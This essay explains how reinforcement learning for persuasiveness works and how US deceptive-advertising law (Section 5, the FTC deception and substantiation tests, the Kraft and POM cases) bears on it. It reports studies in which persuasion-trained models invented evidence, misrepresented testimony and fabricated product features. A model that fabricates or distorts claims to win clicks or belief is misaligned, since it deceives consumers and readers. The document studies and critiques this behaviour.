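# What deceptive advertising law implies for training language models to persuade

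## What is training for persuasiveness, and what does advertising law forbid?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Training such a model to be persuasive means adjusting it so that its text more often leads readers to do or believe something, such as clicking on an advertisement, buying a product or changing their mind. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used click rates on past advertisements to train a model that writes new ones. Advertising law has dealt with persuasion by human sellers for more than a century. Its central rule in the United States is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce.

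### How reinforcement learning changes what a model writes

A language model gains most of its knowledge in a first phase of training called pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After pretraining alone, it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later phases, gives an example. A large pretrained model was asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave the right name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. A model that had gone through the later phases answered in two sentences.

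Reinforcement learning is one of those later phases, and it repeats a short cycle. The model receives a prompt, such as a request for a running shoe advertisement, and writes several different drafts. A scoring procedure gives each draft a number, called the reward. An algorithm then makes small changes to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make wording like that of the high-scoring drafts more likely and wording like that of the low-scoring drafts less likely. The scores alone determine the direction of these changes, so nobody has to write an example answer for the model to copy.

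The algorithm learns from the differences between drafts. Lambert points out that if the sampled answers to a question are all right or all wrong, it learns almost nothing from comparing them. The procedure also doesn't record why a draft did well. If five drafts of an advertisement for the running shoes are much alike, except that one invents an endorsement by doctors, and that draft scores highest, the adjustment makes the model more likely to invent endorsements.

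Engineers often write the aim of this training as making the following quantity as large as possible, on average, over many prompts *x* and drafts *y*:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL

Here *r* is the reward. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those before this phase, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that drift. The second term keeps the model close to its starting point. This helps stop the text from degenerating into odd phrasing that happens to score well, but it does not check whether a draft is true.

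For many tasks no formula can produce the score, and a person cannot grade every draft in a long training run. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the grade. They collect pairs of texts, record which one people preferred, and fit the reward model to those choices. The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

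P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Two texts with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a text that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being chosen over it. Once the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices, the reward model can score texts that nobody has compared. Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy at best and warns of over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the score after it has stopped tracking what the developers wanted.

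### Rewards for helpfulness, correctness and persuasion

The training cycle is the same whatever the reward, so the choice of reward determines how the model learns to write. Developers train general-purpose assistants mainly with two kinds of reward. A reward for helpfulness depends on people's judgement of quality. In Lambert's example, a model is asked to explain opportunity cost in economics, and the grader has to weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness because no single answer is the right one. A reward for correctness doesn't require that judgement. A model asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise, however confident it sounds. For computer code, the check is often whether the program passes a set of tests.

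A persuasion reward measures how much a model changes its reader's belief. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a "sender" model argues for a conclusion over several rounds. After each round, a "receiver", also a language model in their experiments, reports how probable it finds that conclusion, from 0 to 1. The sender's effectiveness is the receiver's final belief minus its initial belief. A sender that moves the receiver from 0.1 to 0.8 scores 0.7, whether it cited the evidence or made some up. The reward in their basic training runs added a small bonus for correct formatting and nothing for truth. This reward is outcome-only, meaning that it depends on whether the audience was persuaded and not on how. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their definition, and they describe acceptable persuasion as raising the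 belief score while keeping a separate alignment score above a set minimum.

Other researchers have built similar rewards. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports using reinforcement learning to train a small model, with 3 billion parameters, against a single receiver model. It became markedly more persuasive and kept much of that advantage against receivers from other developers, which suggests that it had learned more than how to persuade one particular model. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) presents a method for long conversations that probes the listener's belief along the way and rewards individual steps as well as the result. The step rewards give the algorithm more to learn from, but they still track belief, and they don't safeguard honesty unless they also measure it.

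Clicks and purchases work the same way as belief scores, with real people as the receivers. Sellers care most about purchases, but these are rare and are a noisy signal, so Jiang and colleagues settled for clicks.

Helpfulness and persuasion overlap more than their definitions suggest. A person who grades an explanation can fall for a confident error, so training for helpfulness also rewards some persuasion by accident. But the grader is at least trying to judge accuracy, while someone who clicks on an advertisement is not grading it at all. A persuasion reward doesn't always favour falsehood, since a plain account of a real advantage may sell best, but it does when a false draft would sell better than any true one.

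### From buyer beware to Section 5

Human sellers have always faced that temptation, and for a long time American courts mostly left buyers to look after themselves, under the maxim *caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware"). Some of the early pressure for change came from the advertising business. According to *The historic development of modern US advertising regulation*, reformers proposed a model criminal code for the states, while advertising clubs and then local Better Business Bureaus settled disputes informally.

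Congress created the FTC in 1914, chiefly out of concern about monopolies. Section 5 originally outlawed only "unfair methods of competition", but the FTC also used it against false advertising, on the theory that a dishonest seller takes customers from honest ones. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that theory in *Federal Trade Commission v. Winsted Hosiery Co* (1922). The company sold underwear under labels such as "Natural Wool", though some of it was as little as 10% wool, and the Court upheld the FTC's order against it.

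A 1931 Supreme Court case about Marmola, a weight-loss remedy made of dried thyroid and laxatives, exposed the weakness of the theory. According to the FTC's history of the case, the agency had found the product ineffective and possibly dangerous. The Court accepted that the FTC's order would have stood if protecting the public were enough. But it ruled against the agency because Section 5 required an effect on competition, and nobody had shown that Marmola's advertisements had taken sales from any rival.

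A second problem was how much suspicion the law should expect of a buyer. Oxford University Press' *Buyer beware* (2015) illustrates this with two encyclopedia cases. In 1925 a federal appeals court considered a "free" encyclopedia that came with a compulsory $49 charge for research services. The judges conceded that "a very stupid person might be misled" but found nothing unlawful. A later seller told customers that they had been specially chosen for a free set, then charged them $69.50 for ten years of supplements. The appeals court again refused to believe that anyone would be so foolish, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Education Soc* (1937). Justice Hugo Black wrote that "Laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious."

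Congress dealt with the Marmola problem a few months later. The Wheeler–Lea Act, formally *An Act to amend the Act creating the Federal Trade Commission* (1938), added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce" to what Section 5 prohibits. The FTC could then act against an advertisement for misleading consumers, without proving that it had harmed a competitor. The core wording has barely changed since, though the U.S. Code's *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission* now covers practices "in or affecting commerce".

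### The three-part test for deception

The 1938 Act did not define a deceptive practice. The FTC and the courts worked that out case by case, until the FTC (1983) drew the cases together in a policy statement, sent as a letter to the chairman of a congressional committee. Two commissioners dissented. Under the statement, the FTC will find deception where three conditions hold:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
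2. The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller aims at a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about the product.

Suppose a shop advertises a jacket as waterproof, but it lets in rain. The advertisement meets all three conditions because the claim is false, a reasonable shopper would believe it, and people choose jackets on that basis. The FTC does not have to find a customer who was actually misled, because the first condition requires only that the claim be *likely* to mislead. The shop is not responsible if a buyer unreasonably concludes that the jacket is suitable for deep-sea diving.

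Regulators judge an advertisement by the net impression it makes as a whole. They tolerate puffery, which is vague praise that nobody takes as fact, but they require substantiation, meaning that an advertiser must have evidence for an objective claim before making it. Section 5 separately forbids unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

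The test is still in use. The FTC (2016) restated it in an enforcement policy, and the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposal to apply Section 5 to AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends.

### Who else enforces such law

The FTC is one of several enforcers of deceptive advertising law. State attorneys general bring cases under their states' consumer protection statutes, many of which follow the wording of Section 5.

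Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a 1946 federal trademark statute that also covers misrepresentation in commercial advertising. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2014 that they must show injury to their sales or business reputation (summarised in SCOTUSblog's *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc*). The Court also said that consumers who bought a disappointing product cannot sue under the Act (quoted in Truth in Advertising's *Lanham Act Gets Makeover*).

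In the European Union, national authorities enforce the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), which bans misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers. In 2025, the United Kingdom replaced its version of those rules with provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority and local trading standards services enforce the new provisions.

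### Two different measurements

Suppose a company tests two drafts of an advertisement for a vitamin pill. The accurate draft gets 30 clicks per thousand viewers. The other, which falsely promises a cure for arthritis, gets 40. A reward based on clicks ranks the false draft higher, and a model trained on that reward learns to write more drafts like it. Under the 1983 test, the false draft is deceptive regardless of how many clicks it gets.

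A claim is material if it is likely to affect what buyers choose, and a persuasion reward similarly rises when a text affects what readers choose. Training on this reward therefore tends to favour claims that would count as material, although tone or rhythm can also win clicks without any claim. The reward does not measure whether the text is likely to mislead, which is the first condition of the legal test.

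The legal process is also much slower than training. Under the 1938 Act, the FTC issues a complaint, holds a hearing at least thirty days later, makes findings and then orders the company to stop, subject to review by a federal court. Reinforcement learning scores large numbers of drafts before any consumer has read one. For the legal test to affect training, someone has to turn it into a score or rule that a machine can apply to every draft.

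Whether a text is legally deceptive depends on what its audience is likely to take from it, but training for persuasiveness measures only what the audience does afterward. Can the legal test set limits on this training?

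## What happens to accuracy when a model is rewarded for persuading?

An outcome-only reward doesn't depend on accuracy, but training on it doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on the effect in practice, though one did not measure accuracy. The reward came from real people in some of the studies and from language models standing in for the audience in others.

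### AdLlama and Facebook click rates

In 2021, Microsoft researchers published a method for writing text advertisements with reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues describe a later system, AdLlama, which Meta tested on Facebook in 2024. AdLlama suggests new versions of an advertiser's wording. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of one advertisement.

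An advertisement's click rate depends on the picture, the target audience and the type of business as well as the wording, so comparing two unrelated advertisements reveals little about their text. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by using records from an older Meta feature that let advertisers try several human-written texts in the same advertisement. They assembled about 7 million pairs in which only the text differed, marked whichever text had the higher click rate as preferred, and fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry method. On new pairs, it picked the text with the higher click rate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

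Training then adjusted the language model to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL − α · length(*y*)

The first two terms are the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The third, weighted by α, is a penalty for length, which the researchers added because the model tended to write texts that were too long. The formula has no term for truth, so a draft loses no points for promising something that the product can't do.

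Jiang and colleagues also encountered over-optimization. After a certain number of training steps, the reward model's scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. They used a second reward model, fitted to different data, and a small set of human judgements to choose among saved versions of the model.

In the ten-week test, from February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected examples. The click rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their advertisements, an average of 19.9 each compared with 16.8.

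Jiang and colleagues do not report whether the texts were accurate. Their list of things a future version might take into account includes creativity and following an advertiser's instructions about tone, but not truth. An advertiser must select a text before the public sees it, so a person has a chance to remove a false claim. However, the extra clicks could have come from clearer writing, exaggeration or both, and it's impossible to tell which from click rates alone.

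### Sales pitches for simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, checked for false claims, but they used simulated customers. They took descriptions of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon and had a language model write two sales pitches for each. They told the model to encourage customers to buy the product while staying true to the description. Twenty customers, all simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then read both pitches and chose one. Each customer had a short biography, and some biographies described film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

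El and Zou trained the model to imitate whichever of two pitches most customers chose, and discarded the other. This is simpler than the training cycle used for AdLlama because the model only copies successful drafts, but in both cases the reward does not depend on whether the text is true. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' written comments on the pitches.

The experiment used two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters, and tested the results on 1,024 other products. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

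| Model and training | Contests won against its untrained version | Pitches with misrepresentation, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou summarise these results as a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The "sales" figure is an excess win rate. Simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the untrained version's 56.3% of the time, 6.3 percentage points above an even split. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand.

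The two figures also come from different training runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points was trained only on winning pitches, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise was in the Llama model that also learned from comments. The evidence for that rise is weak, because it came entirely from one of El and Zou's three runs of the GPT-4o check. In the other two, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training.

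The wording of the check is another weakness. El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised conduct likely to count as an unfair or deceptive practice, a phrase they took from Section 5. A pitch that invents a product feature is deceptive but doesn't recommend deception to anyone, so the check could miss it. Even so, human annotation matched GPT-4o's answers on 18 of 20 sample pitches.

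In one of their examples, the description of a case for a Garmin watch did not say what the case was made of. The untrained model didn't mention the material either. The model trained on winning pitches mentioned "high-quality materials", and the model also trained on comments described "soft and flexible silicone". The silicone claim is a fabrication even if it happens to be true, because nothing in the description supports it.

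The evidence is stronger for a second set of simulated customers, whom El and Zou described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. For them, misrepresentation by the Llama model that learned from comments rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and it rose in all three checks. Across both sets of customers, average misrepresentation rose in all eight training runs, although several of the increases were small compared with the variation between checks.

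El and Zou repeated the experiment with social media posts about news articles, and the results were mixed. They counted a post as disinformation if it contained figures that were not in the article. The disinformation rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for the Qwen model that learned from comments. It fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for the equivalent Llama model, even though simulated readers preferred the trained model's posts. With the second set of readers, disinformation fell in three of the four runs. Training a model to win approval can therefore make it more accurate in some respects.

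El and Zou also tested whether real people shared the simulated customers' preferences. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred that model's pitches 55.9% of the time. The close match suggests that simulated customers can predict reasonably well which pitch people will prefer. But 925 choices by 38 people are weaker evidence than 925 independent opinions, and El and Zou didn't ask whether anyone had noticed or believed a false claim.

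### A reward model that chooses replies for real people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, measured persuasion and accuracy in three experiments with 42,357 people in the United Kingdom. Some people joined more than one experiment, so the experiments had 76,977 participants in total. Most participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position.

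Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the models' messages, and a version with web search to grade each claim's accuracy. In a sample of messages, these grades agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

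Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training, meaning any training after pretraining, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. They also found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. These findings cover several kinds of training, only one of which rewarded persuasion.

For that method, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to serve as a reward model, predicting how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the model talking to participants wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one to send. The researchers didn't use the reward model to adjust the model that wrote the replies.

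With two open Llama models, this selection added 2.32 points to an average persuasive effect of 7.3 points, an increase of about a third. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. With commercial models such as GPT-4.5, selection added only 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice to make much difference.

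Accuracy fell much more between two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. The versions differed in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining. Outsiders can't see what that training rewarded, so the comparison doesn't show that a reward for persuasion caused these changes.

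When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, the share of claims that were accurate rose by 4.89 percentage points, but persuasiveness did not measurably change.

The reward model itself therefore made replies clearly more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Training with the same reward may have larger effects, because reinforcement learning can make rare replies common, whereas selection can only pick from replies the model would have written anyway.

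### Fabricated evidence in simulated trials

In experiments published in October 2026, Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model, the "sender". The sender played a prosecutor in a real case from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, taken from records that run from 1674 to 1913. It received a list of the evidence and had three turns to convince the "receiver", another language model, that the defendant was guilty. The researchers instructed the sender to be honest about what it presented.

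The list of evidence makes fabrication easier to measure here than in most persuasion experiments. If the prosecutor refers to a witness, document or date that is in neither the list nor the description of the charge, the prosecutor has made it up. Wei and colleagues trained their models on 1,121 cases and tested them on 100 others. The reward was the change in the receiver's belief in the defendant's guilt.

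The researchers used two kinds of receiver. A neutral one initially assigned a 50% probability to guilt. A stubborn one started at 10% and was instructed to demand overwhelming evidence. Before training, a sender with 4 billion parameters raised the stubborn receiver's probability by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 86 points, close to the maximum possible 90.

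Over the same training, fabrications against the stubborn receiver rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end, nearly every game against this receiver contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games against the neutral receiver. This is probably because only strong evidence persuades a sceptical listener, so when the real evidence is weak, the sender can earn a high reward by inventing stronger evidence.

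In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not exist in the period the records cover. The model also wrote that the bag was in a room only one defendant could enter, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door. Wei and colleagues count this second kind of error separately, as misrepresentation, because it distorts real evidence. Misrepresentation also increased with training, as did attempts to dictate what the receiver should believe.

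After training only on the courtroom cases, the models also made substantially more fabricated claims in two other tasks. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the number more than doubled. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using a list that records whether it has features such as a garage or a basement. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, using five statements about diet and exercise, three of which are true. The nutrition test was narrow because all 28 games used the same five statements.

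These counts rely on the judgement of the same language model that played the receiver, under rules that excluded doubtful cases. Human reviewers checked its verdicts on every kind of misconduct in the study, across 30 games, and agreed with 95% of them. Those games came from untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for misconduct, one of the remedies Wei and colleagues tried. None came from the models trained on belief alone, which fabricated the most. Even so, moderate counting errors would be unlikely to explain a sixfold increase.

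The models were also small. An extra experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model gave a similar pattern, but Wei and colleagues did not train anything near the size of the leading commercial models.

### Do false claims persuade better?

A reward for persuasion might increase false claims in two ways. False claims may persuade better than true ones, because a writer who ignores the facts can say whatever is most likely to convince the listener. Making many specific claims may also be persuasive, and a model that makes more of them gets more of them wrong.

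Wei and colleagues present evidence that fits the first explanation. They examined 8,800 courtroom games and recorded which of 42 persuasion techniques the sender used in each. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some models and instructions produce better arguments, so they adjusted for these differences. For example, if a case usually ends with a belief of 0.6 and one game ends at 0.75, the extra 0.15 counts in favour of the techniques used in that game.

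After this adjustment, false information and misrepresentation were among the techniques most strongly associated with a higher final belief. Some honest techniques, such as logical argument, were also positively associated with it.

This doesn't show that the fabrications themselves persuaded the receiver. A game with several fabrications may also contain more claims in total, and the adjustment did not hold the number of claims constant. A more serious problem is that the receiver was told the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that the evidence it did reveal was always true. A receiver that follows these instructions will give an invented confession as much weight as a real one.

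The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the *Science* study's researchers work, urges caution about the first explanation. In *How do AI models persuade?*, it states that the study's findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. It suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they put more information into a conversation, and then turn to weaker material.

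The conversations with real people give this second explanation some support. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions and found that the more factual claims a set produced, the more persuasive it tended to be. Each additional claim corresponded to about 0.30 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. With the emphasis on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% without it.

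They also tested the effect of false claims more directly, by telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, while persuasiveness fell by 0.73 points, which could be due to chance. This is a weak test, because the instruction barely changed how much the model fabricated. In a separate analysis of all their experimental conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

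Both sets of results can be right. In the courtroom game, the supply of evidence is fixed, and the sender has to write three arguments of about 500 words each. A fabrication gives it one more specific claim to make, so fabrications would be associated with larger belief shifts even if true claims were equally persuasive. Researchers could test this by showing real people texts that contain the same number of claims and differ only in how many are true.

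The best remedy for a company training a model depends on which explanation is right. If false claims are more persuasive in themselves, preventing them will reduce sales somewhat. If the number of claims matters most, the company could give the model a longer list of true product facts and might keep much of the benefit. In both cases, a reward based only on outcomes is unsafe because it does not penalize false claims.

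### What simulated audiences can establish

An experiment with a simulated audience can show what a particular reward teaches a model. The model playing the prosecutor did invent the note and video, and its outputs before and after training can be compared whether or not a human juror would have believed them. A company that trains its sales model on simulated customers, which is cheaper and faster than waiting for real purchases, also risks teaching it to invent facts.

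El and Zou point out that simulated customers may also come to resemble the actual market. If people let AI assistants shop for them, a sales model will be selling to another language model, so training against one will closely match how the sales model is used.

Simulations are much weaker evidence of how people respond to false claims. El and Zou's simulated customers read only the two pitches before choosing, so they could not check either against the product description. Real people have outside knowledge, and El and Zou suggest that training on human feedback might produce fewer false claims because people can penalise those they recognise as false.

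How much this helps depends on when the company measures the reward. A click on an advertisement for a silicone watch case counts as a success even if the buyer later finds that the case is hard plastic and returns it. A reward that included returns and complaints would reflect some of these failures, but not false claims that buyers can't easily check, such as those about a vitamin's benefits.

None of the four studies both trained a model on real customers' responses and checked whether its claims became less accurate. AdLlama comes closest, because its reward came from real clicks. Meta could run this check by comparing the accuracy of texts that AdLlama and the imitation model wrote for the same products.

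## When does a persuasive claim become legally misleading?

The invented claim about silicone in El and Zou's watch case pitch would be easy to judge under Section 5. If the case is plastic, the claim is false. If it happens to be silicone but the seller had no evidence of that, the claim is still unlawful, because the FTC requires sellers to have evidence before they make such a claim. Advertisements in which every sentence is true are harder to judge.

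The FTC therefore first identifies the claims an advertisement conveys, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), a case about pomegranate juice advertising.

### Express, implied and reasonable

An express claim is one that the advertiser states outright, and its meaning is clear from its words. An implied claim is one that readers infer. The FTC's 1983 statement gives the example of a Listerine label on which the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" came just before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC found that together the two phrases implied that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds.

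The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text lower down may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. Fine print often fails to correct a false claim for the same reason. A money-back guarantee is no defence either, since it doesn't make up for the buyer's time and trouble in returning the product.

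Sellers are not responsible for unreasonable readings, but reasonable people can read the same words differently. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if most readers understood the other. Misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough.

Misleading only a minority of readers can raise a reward based on clicks. Suppose 3% of people click on an accurate advertisement. A second version leaves 85% of its readers with an accurate impression, and 3% of them click. The other 15% come away with a false belief, and 10% of them click. The overall click rate is then just over 4%, so training would favour the second version.

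### Kraft's five ounces of milk

In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices. It responded with a campaign about the five ounces of milk that go into each slice of Kraft Singles. In one television commercial, a mother considers skimping on her daughter's food but decides against it. She explains that imitation slices use "hardly any milk", but Kraft "has five ounces per slice", so her daughter's bones get the calcium they need. Milk fills a glass to a five-ounce mark.

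Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC found that the commercial implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. It also found that Kraft implied its slices had more calcium than most imitations, which had about the same amount. Kraft appealed to the Seventh Circuit and lost in *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1992).

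The commercial never explicitly stated how much calcium a slice contained. The FTC traced the first implied claim to the word "has", the repetition of "five ounces", the word "so" linking the milk to the calcium, and the picture of the glass. Kraft objected that nobody would think a three-quarter-ounce slice contained five ounces of milk. The court answered that people might well think it contained the *calcium* in five ounces of milk, because the average shopper doesn't know that processing removes some of the calcium.

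Kraft had edited the campaign twice. In January 1986 it changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces", and in March 1987 it added a line of small text giving the correct figure of 70%. The administrative law judge who first heard the case found these changes too confusing and inconspicuous to correct the impression.

Kraft also argued that the difference was not material. In one of its surveys, only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying Singles if they learned about the lost calcium. The FTC relied on other Kraft surveys, in which 71% called calcium very or extremely important to their decision to buy Singles. Expert witnesses agreed that shoppers would prefer a slice with all the calcium to one with 70% of it.

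Kraft's own conduct also counted against it. A television network, Kraft's advertising agency and a consumer group had raised concerns about the claims. A senior executive still recommended keeping the wording because sales were growing for the first time in four years, and credited the growth largely to the advertisements. The FTC inferred that Kraft believed the calcium claim sold cheese, and the court found the inference reasonable.

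A company that trains a model on click rates would have much more detailed evidence of this kind. Kraft could argue that the commercials as a whole, rather than the calcium claim in particular, had raised sales. That argument is weaker for a company whose records compare two versions of a text that differ only in the disputed claim. The data used to train the model to make the claim could then help the FTC prove that the claim was material.

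The FTC often doesn't need proof that a claim is material, because it presumes that express claims, implied claims the seller intended, and claims about health or safety are material. The seller can try to rebut this presumption.

### Proving what readers understood

In Kraft's case, the commissioners relied on their own reading of the advertisements. Kraft argued that they needed outside evidence to find any implied claim, since five officials cannot know how the public understands a commercial. A company could test an advertisement on consumers, find no misleading message, and still lose because the commissioners saw one.

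The Seventh Circuit rejected Kraft's argument that the FTC must have outside evidence to find an implied claim. It held that the FTC may rely on its own analysis when the claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". Implied claims range from obvious to barely discernible, and the less obvious ones need outside evidence, such as consumer testimony, expert opinion or a survey. The court did concede that, as a matter of policy, there was a "compelling argument" in the academic literature for making outside evidence the rule. It also noted that courts generally require such evidence when a competitor sues over an implied claim under the Lanham Act.

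A good survey includes a control group. For Kraft's commercial, researchers could show one group the original and another group a version without the references to milk, then ask both how much calcium a slice contains. Suppose 40% of the first group and 15% of the second answer that it has as much as five ounces of milk. The 15% were guessing or already believed this about cheese, so the researchers can attribute only the difference, 25 percentage points, to the references to milk. The wording of the questions also matters. The FTC discounted one of Kraft's surveys partly because it gave people too few possible answers.

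The 1983 statement does not specify what percentage makes a significant minority. In a 1973 case about Firestone's tyre advertisements, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement had misled 15% of buyers, or even 10%. An advertisement can therefore be deceptive even if a large majority of its audience understood it correctly, though the court's figures are not a fixed threshold.

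The need for such evidence is now disputed for AI products. In its 2026 proposal on distorted outputs, the FTC infers from AI companies' marketing that they promise the best answer their systems can give. Sayyed (2026) objects in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that this inference is not obvious enough to make without surveys or similar evidence about each company's wording. This objection closely follows the rule in Kraft's case, though the FTC could reply that some of the promises are clear on their face.

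### Evidence before the claim

Advertisers' duty to have evidence before they make a claim comes from a 1972 FTC decision about a Pfizer sunburn product. Pfizer had advertised that the product would numb the nerves in burned skin. The FTC announced that making such a claim without a reasonable basis is unlawful "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true", as quoted in a law review note, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*.

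Under the FTC's reasoning, even a true claim can be deceptive, because an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it. A buyer who reads that a cream numbs pain assumes that somebody has checked. If nobody has, the ad misleads the buyer on that point even if the cream works.

The FTC reaffirmed the duty in a 1984 policy statement. It applies to advertising agencies as well as advertisers, and to implied claims as well as express ones. If an advertiser refers to a level of proof, as in "tests prove" or "doctors recommend", it must have at least that much. Otherwise it needs a reasonable basis, and how much evidence that takes depends on six factors:

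- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of obtaining evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Evidence obtained after a claim is published doesn't cure the violation. The FTC may take that evidence into account when deciding whether to bring a case, and it often considers a complaint inappropriate if the claim turns out to be true.

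This substantiation duty depends on the evidence the *advertiser* holds, while the test for fabrication in the training experiments depends on the facts the model received. If the maker of the watch case has a laboratory report identifying the material as silicone, the model's sentence could be a fabrication under that test and still be supported by evidence.

Having the report might not be enough, however, because the 1984 statement requires a firm to "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis. An employee who checks the sentence against the report before publication is relying on it. If the model guesses, nobody checks, and the firm finds the report only later, it is hard to argue that anyone relied on it.

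### How much proof a health claim needs

POM Wonderful sold pomegranate juice and supplements. By 2010, the company, its owners and an affiliate had spent more than $35 million on research, but there were problems with how POM described the results.

In one study of patients with narrowed arteries, ten drank the juice for a year and nine did not. A measure of plaque fell by up to 30% in those who drank it. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then compared the juice with a placebo and found no significant difference in arterial thickness. POM later ran a $1 million campaign that featured the 30% figure and mentioned neither trial.

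POM was also selective in describing a study on erectile dysfunction. On a validated questionnaire, any benefit from the juice could easily have been due to chance. POM instead advertised the result of a single unvalidated question, on which 47% of men reported an improvement with the juice and 32% with the placebo. Even that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

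The FTC distinguishes *efficacy claims*, that a product works ("this juice protects your heart"), from *establishment claims*, that science has shown it works. For an efficacy claim, the FTC uses the six factors to decide how much evidence is reasonable. For an establishment claim, the advertiser needs the proof it cited or, if it suggested scientific proof only in general terms, enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the field.

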